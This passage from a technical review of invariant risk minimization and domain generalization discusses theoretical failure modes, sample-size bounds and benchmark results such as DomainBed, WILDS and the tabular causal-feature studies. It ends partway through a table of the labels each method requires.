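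## How many environments are needed, and when the objectives fail

Two training environments were enough for IRMv1 to single out the shape predictor in the small version of Colored MNIST, where colour is the only feature whose link to the label changes. Photographs and clinical notes may have hundreds of such features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs when there are many of them.

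### One more environment than unstable features

In their model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two groups of hidden features. The stable features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and the unstable features $z_e$ do not:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The mean $\mu_e$ and the variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment e. The learner sees only x = f($z_c$, $z_e$), where f mixes the features without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from every environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

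Let f be linear, let d be the number of unstable features and let m be the number of training environments. If m is greater than d, every useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the unstable features. If m is d or less, the solution with the lowest loss always uses some of them. The first result requires the environments to be in general position, meaning their means and variances have no special relationship to each other. The second requires their means to be linearly independent. Parameters drawn at random meet these conditions with probability 1.

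IRM can fail when unstable features combine into one that satisfies its constraint in every training environment. Suppose the label shifts an image's colour by 1 unit and its brightness by 2 in one environment, and colour by 2 and brightness by 1 in the other. Both features have independent noise with variance 1, and the labels are balanced. Neither feature satisfies the constraint alone, but their sum s does. It shifts by 3 and has variance 2 in both environments, so the log-odds of the label given s are 3s in both.

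A representation that contains the stable features and the sum s satisfies IRM's constraint, and it has a lower loss than the stable features alone because it carries more information. The sum alone predicts the label with 98% accuracy in both environments. Its risk is also equal in the two, so V-REx does not penalise it either. In a new environment where both shifts change sign, a predictor based on the sum is right only 2% of the time.

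A third training environment can reveal the problem. If the label shifts colour and brightness by 1 each in that environment, s shifts by only 2 and the log-odds fall to 2s. No other weighted sum of colour and brightness has the same relationship to the label in all three environments.

With more features, the proof looks for a direction p that satisfies

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu$$

in every training environment, with the same constant $\tilde\mu$ each time. The projection $p^\top z_e$ then has the same relationship to the label in all of them. This gives m linear equations in d unknowns, which have a solution whenever the means are linearly independent. Each new environment takes away one degree of freedom. With six unstable features, a representation that satisfies the constraint can include five independent combinations of them after two environments, one after six, and none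 after seven.

The predictor also doesn't have to use the stable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, as long as the labels are not too unbalanced, the projection alone makes fewer errors than the stable features in any training environment where it separates the two labels more clearly. If the stable features in the example gave 75% accuracy, a predictor that used only colour and brightness would score better on the IRM objective than one that used only the stable features.

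A simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues agrees with the theorem. They generated data with three stable features, which allowed 71.9% accuracy on familiar data, and six unstable features, which allowed 99.8%. They trained IRM on increasing numbers of environments and tested it with the unstable correlations reversed. IRM failed about as badly as ERM with fewer than six environments and came close to the best invariant predictor with seven or more. With exactly six it sometimes succeeded, perhaps because the optimiser had trouble finding the single bad combination that remained. The researchers had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully, because otherwise training often collapsed to the ERM solution.

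The original IRM paper had a similar theorem that required more environments, roughly D − r + D/r for D inputs and a representation of rank r. An image with 1,000 pixels and a representation of rank 3 would need about 1,330, even if only a few features were unstable. The newer bound depends only on the number of unstable features, and fewer environments are provably not enough. In practice, an analyst doesn't know how many unstable features a photograph has, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect them to far outnumber the environments in complex data.

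### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

When f is non-linear and the representation can be any function, counting degrees of freedom no longer works. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that follows one rule near the training data and another elsewhere.

One counterexample to IRM uses a ball around each cluster of unstable features in the training data, large enough to contain nearly all of that cluster. The representation outputs only the stable features inside the balls, but outside them it outputs all the features, and the classifier uses them as ERM would. On training data, this predictor almost always gives the same answer as the best invariant predictor, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a distant environment, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM.

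For unstable features with noise variance 1, and any ε > 1 that sets the size of the balls, the share of training examples outside them is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d\,\min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 1,000 unstable features and ε = 1.5, this probability is less than one in ten trillion, so no realistic dataset would contain such an example. If there are ten training environments, and a new environment's mean lies about 4.2 times as far from every training cluster as a typical example lies from the centre of its own, the theorem implies that the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of the new examples. If the unstable correlations also reverse strongly enough, and relying on them worked reasonably well for ERM in every training environment, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97%.

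The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRMv1 objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. There is no obvious reason for training to produce a rule that changes abruptly at the edge of the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST, every combination of shape and colour occurs in every environment, so a single image is not enough to identify its environment. The result is more worrying for data such as hospital scans, where each source may occupy its own region of the input space.

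### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a failure of IRMv1 that does not depend on the number of environments. It occurs in the small version of Colored MNIST when there is less label noise. In this example, 10% of labels are flipped, so shape has a correlation of 0.8 with the label instead of 0.5. Colour's correlation with the label, c, is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other.

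For a predictor f = a·shape + b·colour with half the squared error as the loss, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is

$$E[f^2]-E[fY]=a^2+b^2-0.8a+cb(1.6a-1).$$

It has to be zero for both values of c, so b(1.6a − 1) must be zero, which means either b = 0 or a = 0.625. If b = 0, the solution is the zero predictor or the invariant predictor, 0.8·shape. If a = 0.625, c drops out of the equation and b² = 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.625² ≈ 0.109, so b is about 0.33 or −0.33. If shape were less correlated with the label, as in the original Colored MNIST, b² would be negative and these two extra solutions would not exist.

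| Predictor | Weight on shape / colour | Loss, c = 0.6 | Loss, c = 0.5 | Loss, c = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Invariant predictor | 0.80 / 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Extra solution | 0.625 / 0.33 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

The extra solution has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so IRMv1 selects it when λ is large. This solution relies on colour more than the ERM predictor does and has a higher loss when the colour correlation reverses. Kamath and colleagues report the same weights and nearly the same losses, except that they give ERM's loss in the reversed environment as 0.28, while the predictor they print has a loss of 0.30. As λ increases from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the extra solution, so a stronger penalty increases the use of colour.

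The penalty misses this use of colour because it tests only whether multiplying all outputs by a common factor would reduce the loss. In the environment with c = 0.6, when an image's shape points to label +1 and its colour agrees, the average label is 0.946 and the predictor outputs 0.956, which is slightly too high. When the colour disagrees, the average label is 0.385 and the predictor outputs 0.294, which is too low. Scaling the outputs up would improve the second group's predictions and worsen the first's, and the two effects on the loss cancel. They also cancel in the other environment, although the average labels there are 0.929 and 0.5. Under IRM's original constraint, which does not restrict the classifier, the classifier could correct each output separately. The corrections needed would differ between the two environments, so the constraint excludes this predictor.

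Adding environments with other values of c doesn't help. The derivative is linear in c, so if it is zero at two values, it is zero at all of them. IRMv1 still selects the extra solution as long as c averages more than about 0.42 across the training environments.

Léon Bottou, a co-inventor of IRM, gave Kamath and colleagues the algebra for working out when this happens. With squared loss, the shape's correlation with the label must exceed about 0.71, which means label noise below 14.6%. With logistic loss, the noise must be below 7.7%. Many real tasks have labels at least that clean.

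In this example, however, the extra solution does limited damage. It gives shape more weight than colour, so it makes the same guess as the invariant predictor on every image and is right 90% of the time in every environment. But it is too confident when the misleading colour agrees with the shape and not confident enough when the two disagree, which matters only to someone who uses the predicted probabilities.

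Trained networks showed a weaker version of the effect. Kamath and colleagues trained networks with 100 random choices of settings, using squared loss. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, but choosing the settings by training performance would have selected a network worse than one that always outputs zero. On the version with less label noise, the two methods did about equally badly, although the algebra predicts that IRMv1 would do worse. The failure was easier to see in a network that processed digit and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-feature calculation.

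### When finding the right invariance is still not enough

The exact form of IRM avoids the extra solution, and under suitable assumptions it needs very few environments. Kamath and colleagues consider families of environments in which the probability of each combination of input and label is an analytic function of some parameters. An analytic function's values in a small region determine it everywhere. If the sets of possible inputs and labels are also finite, almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that satisfies exact IRM across the whole family.

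This is consistent with the rule that environments must outnumber unstable features, because the two results involve different numbers of possible representations. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and almost any pair of environments rules out all the groupings that are not invariant. In the Gaussian model, there are infinitely many weighted sums of the unstable features, so one of them can usually fit whichever few environments the analyst has. For IRMv1, the general guarantee from Kamath and colleagues requires infinitely many training environments, even with finitely many inputs. That guarantee still doesn't exclude the extra solution, because its penalty is zero everywhere.

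Continuous change alone is not enough for either version. Suppose only the colour's reliability changes within the range of training environments, and only the label noise changes beyond it. The relationship between shape and label is then constant throughout training but changes afterwards. An analyst could collect any number of environments from the training range without seeing any sign of this later change.

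IRM can also choose badly among predictors that really are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ in every environment. The label's dependence on the two together varies, so an invariant predictor can use one of them but not both. $X_1$ is 0 in a third of cases everywhere, while $X_2$ is 0 in a share 1/3 + 2θ that depends on the environment. A value of 0 gives no information about the label, so the losses are

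$$R(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta.$$

If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $X_2$. As θ approaches its upper limit of 1/3, $X_2$ is almost always 0 and stops being informative. The predictor then becomes no better than one that always outputs zero, even though the relationship between $X_2$ and the label has not changed.

Requiring the joint distribution of Y and φ(X) to be the same in every environment would exclude $X_2$, because the loss could then not differ between environments. Kamath and colleagues consider this requirement too strict in general. No representation can meet it if label frequencies differ between environments, as they do between most hospitals.

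### What extra environments remove

Each new environment adds a constraint, so the set of invariant predictors can only stay the same or shrink. This helps when the constraint excludes unstable features. But it can also exclude a feature that is useful in every environment if the feature's relationship to the label differs slightly in one of them, perhaps because annotators there made more mistakes.

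Sampling noise alone is enough to cause this. Kamath and colleagues illustrate it with three environments in which 25% of labels are flipped and colour disagrees with the label in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases. IRMv1 with an exact constraint then finds the shape predictor. They next change the figures slightly, as a finite sample might:

| Environment | Shape disagrees with label | Colour disagrees with label |
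|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 25.1% | 30.2% |

Now only the zero predictor satisfies the constraint. With environments 1 and 2 alone, the predictor 0.40·shape − 0.08·colour, which still relies mainly on shape, would also satisfy it, because it makes the derivative zero in both. Two equations in two unknowns usually have a nonzero solution like this one, but the third environment adds an equation that this predictor does not satisfy.

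A finite λ allows small violations of invariance, so IRMv1 gives similar results on the exact and the perturbed figures when λ is small. Above a certain λ, the solution on the perturbed figures drops abruptly to zero. The analyst therefore has to raise λ as the dataset grows, quickly enough to suppress reliance on colour but slowly enough not to penalise noise. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

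Adding an environment can therefore help or hurt. In the Gaussian model with six unstable features, seven environments are better than six. But with small samples or uneven label quality, the seventh may leave nothing useful that satisfies the constraint. One remedy is to allow some slack in the constraint, and the amount of slack then determines how much data the method needs.

### Sample sizes for IRM and ERM

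In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed a relaxed version of IRM that picks the predictor with the lowest loss among those whose average squared derivative is at most ε. How it compares with ERM depends on how the environments differ.

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, and the average label given the whole input stays the same. ERM and IRM then approach the same correct predictor. Let H be the number of candidate predictors, L a bound on the loss and L′ a bound on its derivative. To come within ν of the lowest possible loss with probability 1 − δ, it is enough for ERM to have

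$$n=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$$

examples. For IRM, the bound is the larger of two numbers:

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4H}{\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With a million candidate predictors, L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 examples suffice for ERM and about 14,600 for IRM. These are upper bounds, so either method may need fewer, but they give no reason to prefer one method over the other. The bounds assume that the correct predictor is among the candidates and that the inputs of every environment cover the same range.

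If the input contains effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased however much data it has. IRM comes within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the correct weights once it has

$$n=\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$$

examples. With the same numbers, that is about 28,000 examples for a distance of 0.32. Halving the distance takes 16 times as many.

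This guarantee also assumes that the label is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise of constant variance, that the input is a linear mixture from which those causes can be recovered, and that the environments differ enough that no other candidate comes close to satisfying the constraint. If the label depends on its causes through a polynomial of degree p, the number of environments has to grow like the number of inputs to the power p. A quadratic with 100 inputs would need on the order of 10,000 environments. Colored MNIST falls outside the linear theory because, as Kamath and colleagues note, flipping a label does not amount to adding independent noise, so the extra solution does not contradict the guarantee.

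Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. The two performed similarly in the covariate-shift version, where shape determined the label completely and the colour correlation came from selecting images. IRM did better in the original version, in one where colour and label shared a hidden cause, and in a mixture of the two. In the hidden-cause version, IRM still got 45% of test images wrong, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for random guessing.

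These results suggest asking why a correlation changes before choosing an objective. If the label is a fixed function of the whole input and there is plenty of data, ERM already learns the right predictor and IRM only adds tuning problems. IRM can improve on ERM when the best prediction from the whole input differs between environments.

### Many small environments or a few large ones

Someone collecting data also has to decide how to divide a fixed number of examples among environments. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, addresses this question for ERM. Earlier analyses by Wang and coauthors (2024) and Dwork and coauthors (2026) had concluded that more training domains generally improve performance on new ones, but according to Zheng they assume that each domain already has enough examples. Zheng proposes a minimum number N per domain when there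 are m domains:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2 m}+\frac{\kappa\, d_{vc}}{\epsilon\, h}$$

Here ε is the tolerated excess loss, χ depends on the range of the loss and the desired confidence, $d_{vc}$ measures the complexity of the set of predictors, κ is nearly constant, and h measures how clearly the labels are separated. With the values that Zheng uses for illustration and ε = 0.1, each of m domains needs about 921/m + 50 examples. Ten domains would need 142 examples each and a hundred would need 59, but the number per domain would never fall below 50, however many domains there were.

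The proof has a gap, though. Its last step assumes that the best single classifier on the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each domain. Its loss is actually at least as high, because each separate classifier is the best one for its domain. Suppose the label equals a binary input in one domain and its opposite in another. Separate classifiers make no errors, but any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however large N becomes. Zheng's bound implies that this excess error shrinks to zero as N grows.

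The step is valid if one classifier is best in every domain, but researchers designed invariance objectives for cases where no single classifier is. No experiments support Zheng's bound either. A minimum size per domain is plausible, since an analyst must estimate something in each environment to compare them, but this argument does not establish what that minimum is for IRM or any other invariance objective.

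## Results on natural distribution shifts

Invariance objectives have a much weaker record on natural shifts, such as changes in data between hospitals, cameras and years, than on Colored MNIST. Natural shifts are not designed to defeat ERM, whereas researchers deliberately added the correlation that misleads it in every version of Colored MNIST.

### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who both co-wrote the IRM paper, introduced the DomainBed benchmark suite in 2020. It collects seven existing image datasets, including Colored MNIST. Another, PACS, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three domains and test on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned all methods carefully, no method, including IRM and V-REx, consistently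 beat ERM.

Tuning is a problem in itself, because a user who needs domain generalisation has no data from the new domain with which to choose λ and other settings. Researchers choose them in three ways:

- Training-domain validation sets aside some examples from each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds back one training domain at a time and picks the settings that do best on the domain held back.
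- Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, picks the settings that do best in the test domain itself.

On Colored MNIST, only test-domain validation selects the right predictor. The colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in both training environments, so the other two selection procedures would select the colour rule. This is why IRM and V-REx lost their large lead over ERM on this task when Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a selection procedure.

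The WILDS benchmark followed in 2021 with datasets whose shifts arose in practice. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images, with test images taken several years after the training images. WILDS also supplies a validation set from outside the training distribution, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) used it to choose models for both datasets. Choosing models this way is a compromise between training-domain and test-domain validation, and it requires labels from at least one more source.

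Results on natural distribution shifts resembled those of DomainBed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) uses scores from the public WILDS leaderboard and finds that most methods, including IRM, perform about as well as ERM. The paper's own method outperformed ERM on almost all the datasets tested.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, from October 2026, reports gains on three DomainBed datasets. Its method, SaCRL, mainly penalises whichever of the three environmental conditions the representation comes closest to satisfying. The experimenters froze a ResNet-18, a small image network pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and trained only a few layers on top. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four held-out domains of each dataset:

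| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| V-REx | 62.0 | 73.6 | 55.9 |
| CIRCE | 61.4 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

IRM, V-REx and CIRCE, which each enforce one fixed condition, never beat ERM by more than 0.2 points. SaCRL leads the best of the other methods by 2.1 to 4.2 points, but it is unclear whether invariance is the reason. The experimenters chose its penalty weight by accuracy in the test domain, and ERM has no penalty to tune in this way. SaCRL also minimises the loss on the worst half of the training domains instead of the average loss, which could raise accuracy without any penalty. On PACS, even the smallest of the three violations was statistically significant for every held-out domain, so the trained representations were not exactly invariant in any of the three senses.

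The experimenters also fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18 with photographs held out. SaCRL then scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. However, with the frozen network, SaCRL had gained least on photographs, beating ERM by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 to 2.9 points on the other three PACS domains (paintings, cartoons and sketches). Those larger gains may or may not remain after fine-tuning.

In a benchmark from May 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared nine methods on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks. Each method got its default settings and ten random alternatives on each dataset, and training-domain validation picked the winner. The method closest to the objectives in this field is JAT, which uses adversarial training to make features from different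 domains indistinguishable. The table compares it with ERM, with the best method on each task, and with a network trained on the test domain itself. Figures are mean accuracy in percent:

| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities, from video, sound and motion | 63.0 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| Actions of humans, animals and cartoon figures, from the same inputs | 67.9 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
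| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements over ERM marginal, which fits the sentiment task, but on motor faults the best method, MOOSA, beats ERM by 8 points. MOOSA uses extra training tasks, such as translating one kind of input into another, rather than an invariance penalty. JAT's average exceeds ERM's by 0.5 to 4.1 points in all ten comparisons with several training domains. Adversarial invariance therefore seems to help a little on these data, although it closes only a small part of the gap to a network trained on the test domain. The benchmark does not include IRM or V-REx.

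In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (April 2026) examined whether having stable features is enough to generalize across domains. They trained networks to outline organs and tumours in 3D scans, for example training on CT and testing on MRI. The stable features came from anatomix, a network pre-trained on synthetic images, whose output changes little between scanner types. Their method, MaskGen, gives the network both the raw scan and the anatomix features, and randomly hides some of these inputs during training so that the network cannot rely on the scan alone.

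Diaz and colleagues measured performance by the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 100. With half of the inputs hidden during training, MaskGen beat the stable features alone on five of six validation sets, by 1.0 to 5.9 points, and lost by 0.7 on the sixth. It also beat ERM on all six test sets. MaskGen scored 47.8 to ERM's 24.6 on blood vessels in the brain, and 65.8 to 63.6 on heart scans from patients with more severe disease.

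Diaz and colleagues' theory is less convincing. They argue that the stable features guarantee a minimum level of performance and that the raw scan then improves on it. Their proofs show that MaskGen cannot ignore the stable features, and that unstable features help the best predictor for a given environment. Neither result rules out a network giving the unstable features too much weight in a new environment, as ERM does with colour on Colored MNIST. They also include no IRM or V-REx baseline, because they assume that nobody recorded which environment each scan came from.

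### Causal features in tabular data

In photographs it is hard to say which features are causes of the label. Tables of survey answers or medical records have named columns, so researchers can test the idea behind invariant causal prediction more directly: that a predictor based on the causes of the label should transfer better to new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features into groups:

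- Causal features almost certainly influence the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences them.
- Arguably causal features include all of the causal ones, plus any that plausibly influence the label, even if the label may influence them too.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Education and past smoking count as causal features. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

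Nastl and Hardt trained standard models, such as gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, on each group of features and on all features together. They tuned every method for 50 trials using only data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all features had the highest accuracy in the new domain, within the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as those trained on the narrower causal set in all 16. In each of the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

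IRM, V-REx and three similar methods are designed to find stable relationships, but none beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them. Invariant causal prediction, which has the same aim, reported a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

The causal sets were often very small. For predicting deaths in hospital, the causal set contained 5 of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. Their accuracy in a new domain could therefore be low because they had too little information. But stable features should also lead to a small drop in accuracy between domains, and models using all features had a significantly smaller drop in seven tasks. The causal models had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where they predicted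 the most common label.

To explain why using all the features works, Nastl and Hardt argue that if all domains contain the same kinds of example in different proportions, the classifier that makes the fewest errors in one domain also does so in the others. This is true if the proportions depend only on the features, or if the features fully determine the label, but not in general. The Colored MNIST environments contain the same kinds of image-label pair in different proportions, but the best classifier for p = 0.1 is wrong 90% of the time at p = 0.9.

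Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features Nastl and Hardt call causal were not stable. For the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage, they compared how much each feature's relationship with the label changed between domains. In the income task, place of birth and race count as causal, yet their relationships with income changed a great deal, while those of many non-causal features barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that Nastl and Hardt either misjudged some causes or lacked data on confounders. A causal mechanism should be stable only when the model has all of the mechanism's inputs, and surveys rarely record every cause of a person's income.

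They illustrate the point with simulated data,

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r+\text{noise},$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** holds the other features, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, a linear model with all features wins. If s changes to −1, the model that uses only x wins. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and so is the noise. The expected squared errors in the new domain are then

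$$1+(1-s)^2\|\mathbf b\|^2\ \text{ with all features},\qquad 1+s^2\|\mathbf b\|^2\ \text{ with } x \text{ alone}.$$

So the model with all features is better as long as s is above 0.5. Ignoring an unstable relationship improves predictions only if the relationship loses more than half its strength, which may be why using only causal features seldom helps under moderate shifts. The simulation doesn't connect stability with causation, because if its equation is read as structural, **r** is also a cause of y, with an effect that changes.

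The reply explains the results of Nastl and Hardt but doesn't make causal selection more useful in practice. Experts who sort features by published evidence apparently cannot tell which relationships will hold in another state or hospital. Both papers accept the theory but agree that its assumptions fail in these datasets. Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods must supply real datasets where those methods work. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning is useful for more than choosing features, for example for judging what kind of shift to expect.

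### Whether the benchmarks can show a benefit

An invariant model can score higher on a benchmark only if relying on a spurious feature lowers accuracy at test time. If the Colored MNIST test environment had p = 0.2 instead of 0.9, the colour rule would score higher than the shape rule.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks do not reveal whether a model relies on spurious features, and they derive conditions under which a shift would. Their main evidence is accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. If a benchmark reversed an important spurious correlation, models that used the correlation would do better on familiar data and worse on shifted data, so the pattern should disappear. They find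 that most of the leading datasets still show it.

Other researchers had noticed this in particular datasets. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out that in standard domain generalisation datasets, such as VLCS, the features that mark a domain do not correlate with the classes. PACS has dogs and guitars in every style, so a network gains little from associating cartoons with a particular object. *Spawrious* (2023) adds that the test images in FMoW were taken at a different time from the training images but do not reverse the correlations found in the training images. Waterbirds has a strong spurious correlation but no unseen test domain.

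Accuracy on the line across a whole test set can also hide failures on parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained over half of the test set. A search like this can find groups by chance, but they report that the examples in a group are similar in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

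The pattern depends on the training data as well as on the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on Colored MNIST showed accuracy on the line when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift. The same reversal occurred on a modified version of FMoW with label noise, unless training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong labels. A benchmark with clean labels may therefore understate the harm a spurious feature causes in a noisier dataset.

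Test sets from new sources can also fail as tests of robustness because they share the training set's shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) studied question-answering models with known shortcuts. Some of the external datasets that researchers use to test robustness measured reliance on these shortcuts less well than an ordinary test on familiar data.

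These findings explain why a benefit might not show up in DomainBed, but they don't imply that better benchmarks would reveal one. The methods also mostly failed to remove harmful correlations in datasets known to contain them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted spurious correlations in clinical data and reversed them at test time. Domain generalisation methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM did worse than chance, and even then they did far worse than a model trained without the planted correlation. The penalties that Tan and colleagues tested also did little better than ERM when correlations between hospitals and labels were reversed.

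Colored MNIST may be unusually easy in this respect, because one very visible feature changes a lot. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods that compare groups or simple statistics are suited to strong shifts in a few dimensions, but not to the subtle, high-dimensional shifts in DomainBed. Even on Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM can be small. In one of the paper's experiments, it was 3 points with 500 training images and 1 point with 2,000.

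Selecting benchmarks by whether ERM fails on them is also risky. Such a collection can show which methods work when a correlation reverses, but not how often correlations reverse in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change the data for reasons unrelated to any method's performance.

### What pre-training changes

DomainBed and most later image benchmarks start from networks pre-trained on large collections of photographs. Such a network already has useful features for the shape of a dog before it is trained on PACS, so ERM has less need for shortcuts. According to *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, SaCRL, ERM and IRM tie on PACS photographs because these resemble ImageNet and the pre-trained network is already near its ceiling on them.

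This also makes it less clear what counts as an unseen domain. ImageNet pre-training includes many photographs, even if the experimenter holds out the photographs in PACS. Diaz and colleagues avoid the problem by using features from a network trained only on synthetic images, so its training data included none of their test scans.

Better features do not stop ERM from using a shortcut that lowers its training loss, such as colour in Colored MNIST. BERT was pretrained on a large body of text, but after Tan and colleagues trained it with ERM, it still did poorly on two of their three tasks when the correlation reversed. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

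### Experiments that could separate the explanations

At least four explanations fit the ties between ERM and invariance objectives, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test domain punishes no shortcut | Remove a suspected shortcut by hand, for example by masking backgrounds, and train ERM | Accuracy in the test domain does not rise |
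| Researchers choose the wrong settings | Tune every method on the test domain as well as on the training domains | Invariance objectives beat ERM only with test-domain tuning |
| The objective fails to remove the shortcut | Compare the objective with removal by hand | Removal by hand helps much more |
| Pre-training leaves little to gain | Run each objective from scratch, on a frozen network and with full fine-tuning, for every held-out domain | The lead over ERM shrinks as the starting features improve |

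Colored MNIST gives a clear result. Removing colour by hand greatly raises ERM's test accuracy, so relying on colour does hurt performance in the test domain, and IRM recovers most of that gain when its settings are favourable. This check is harder on PACS or Camelyon17 because nobody knows in advance which feature to mask.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan et al., 2022) suggests splitting a method's error into components instead of comparing only final accuracies. One simple version is to freeze the trained representation and refit its last layer with labels from the test domain. If accuracy rises sharply, the representation kept the useful information, but the original classifier relied on the wrong part of the representation. If accuracy stays low, either the network never learned that information or the penalty removed it. Running the same check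 on an ERM network would help to tell which.

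## What labels each method needs

Every alternative to ERM depends on extra information or on an assumption that replaces it. For example, someone who masks a background has to know that the background is the problem. In the table, target labels are task labels from the environment where people will use the predictor.

| Method | Task labels | Attribute labels | Environment labels | Counterfactual pairs | Target labels | Causal direction or other assumption |
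|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |
| Independence penalty | Yes | Every training example | No | No | No | Causal direction and source of the association |
| IRM, V-REx, feature alignment | Yes | No | Every training example | No | No | Which relationship stays stable |
| Group DRO | Yes | Training and validation | No | No | No | Which attribute matters |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | Validation only | No | No | No | ERM's mistakes reveal the shortcut |
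| Last-layer retraining | Yes | A small balanced set | No | No | No | The network has learned the stable feature |
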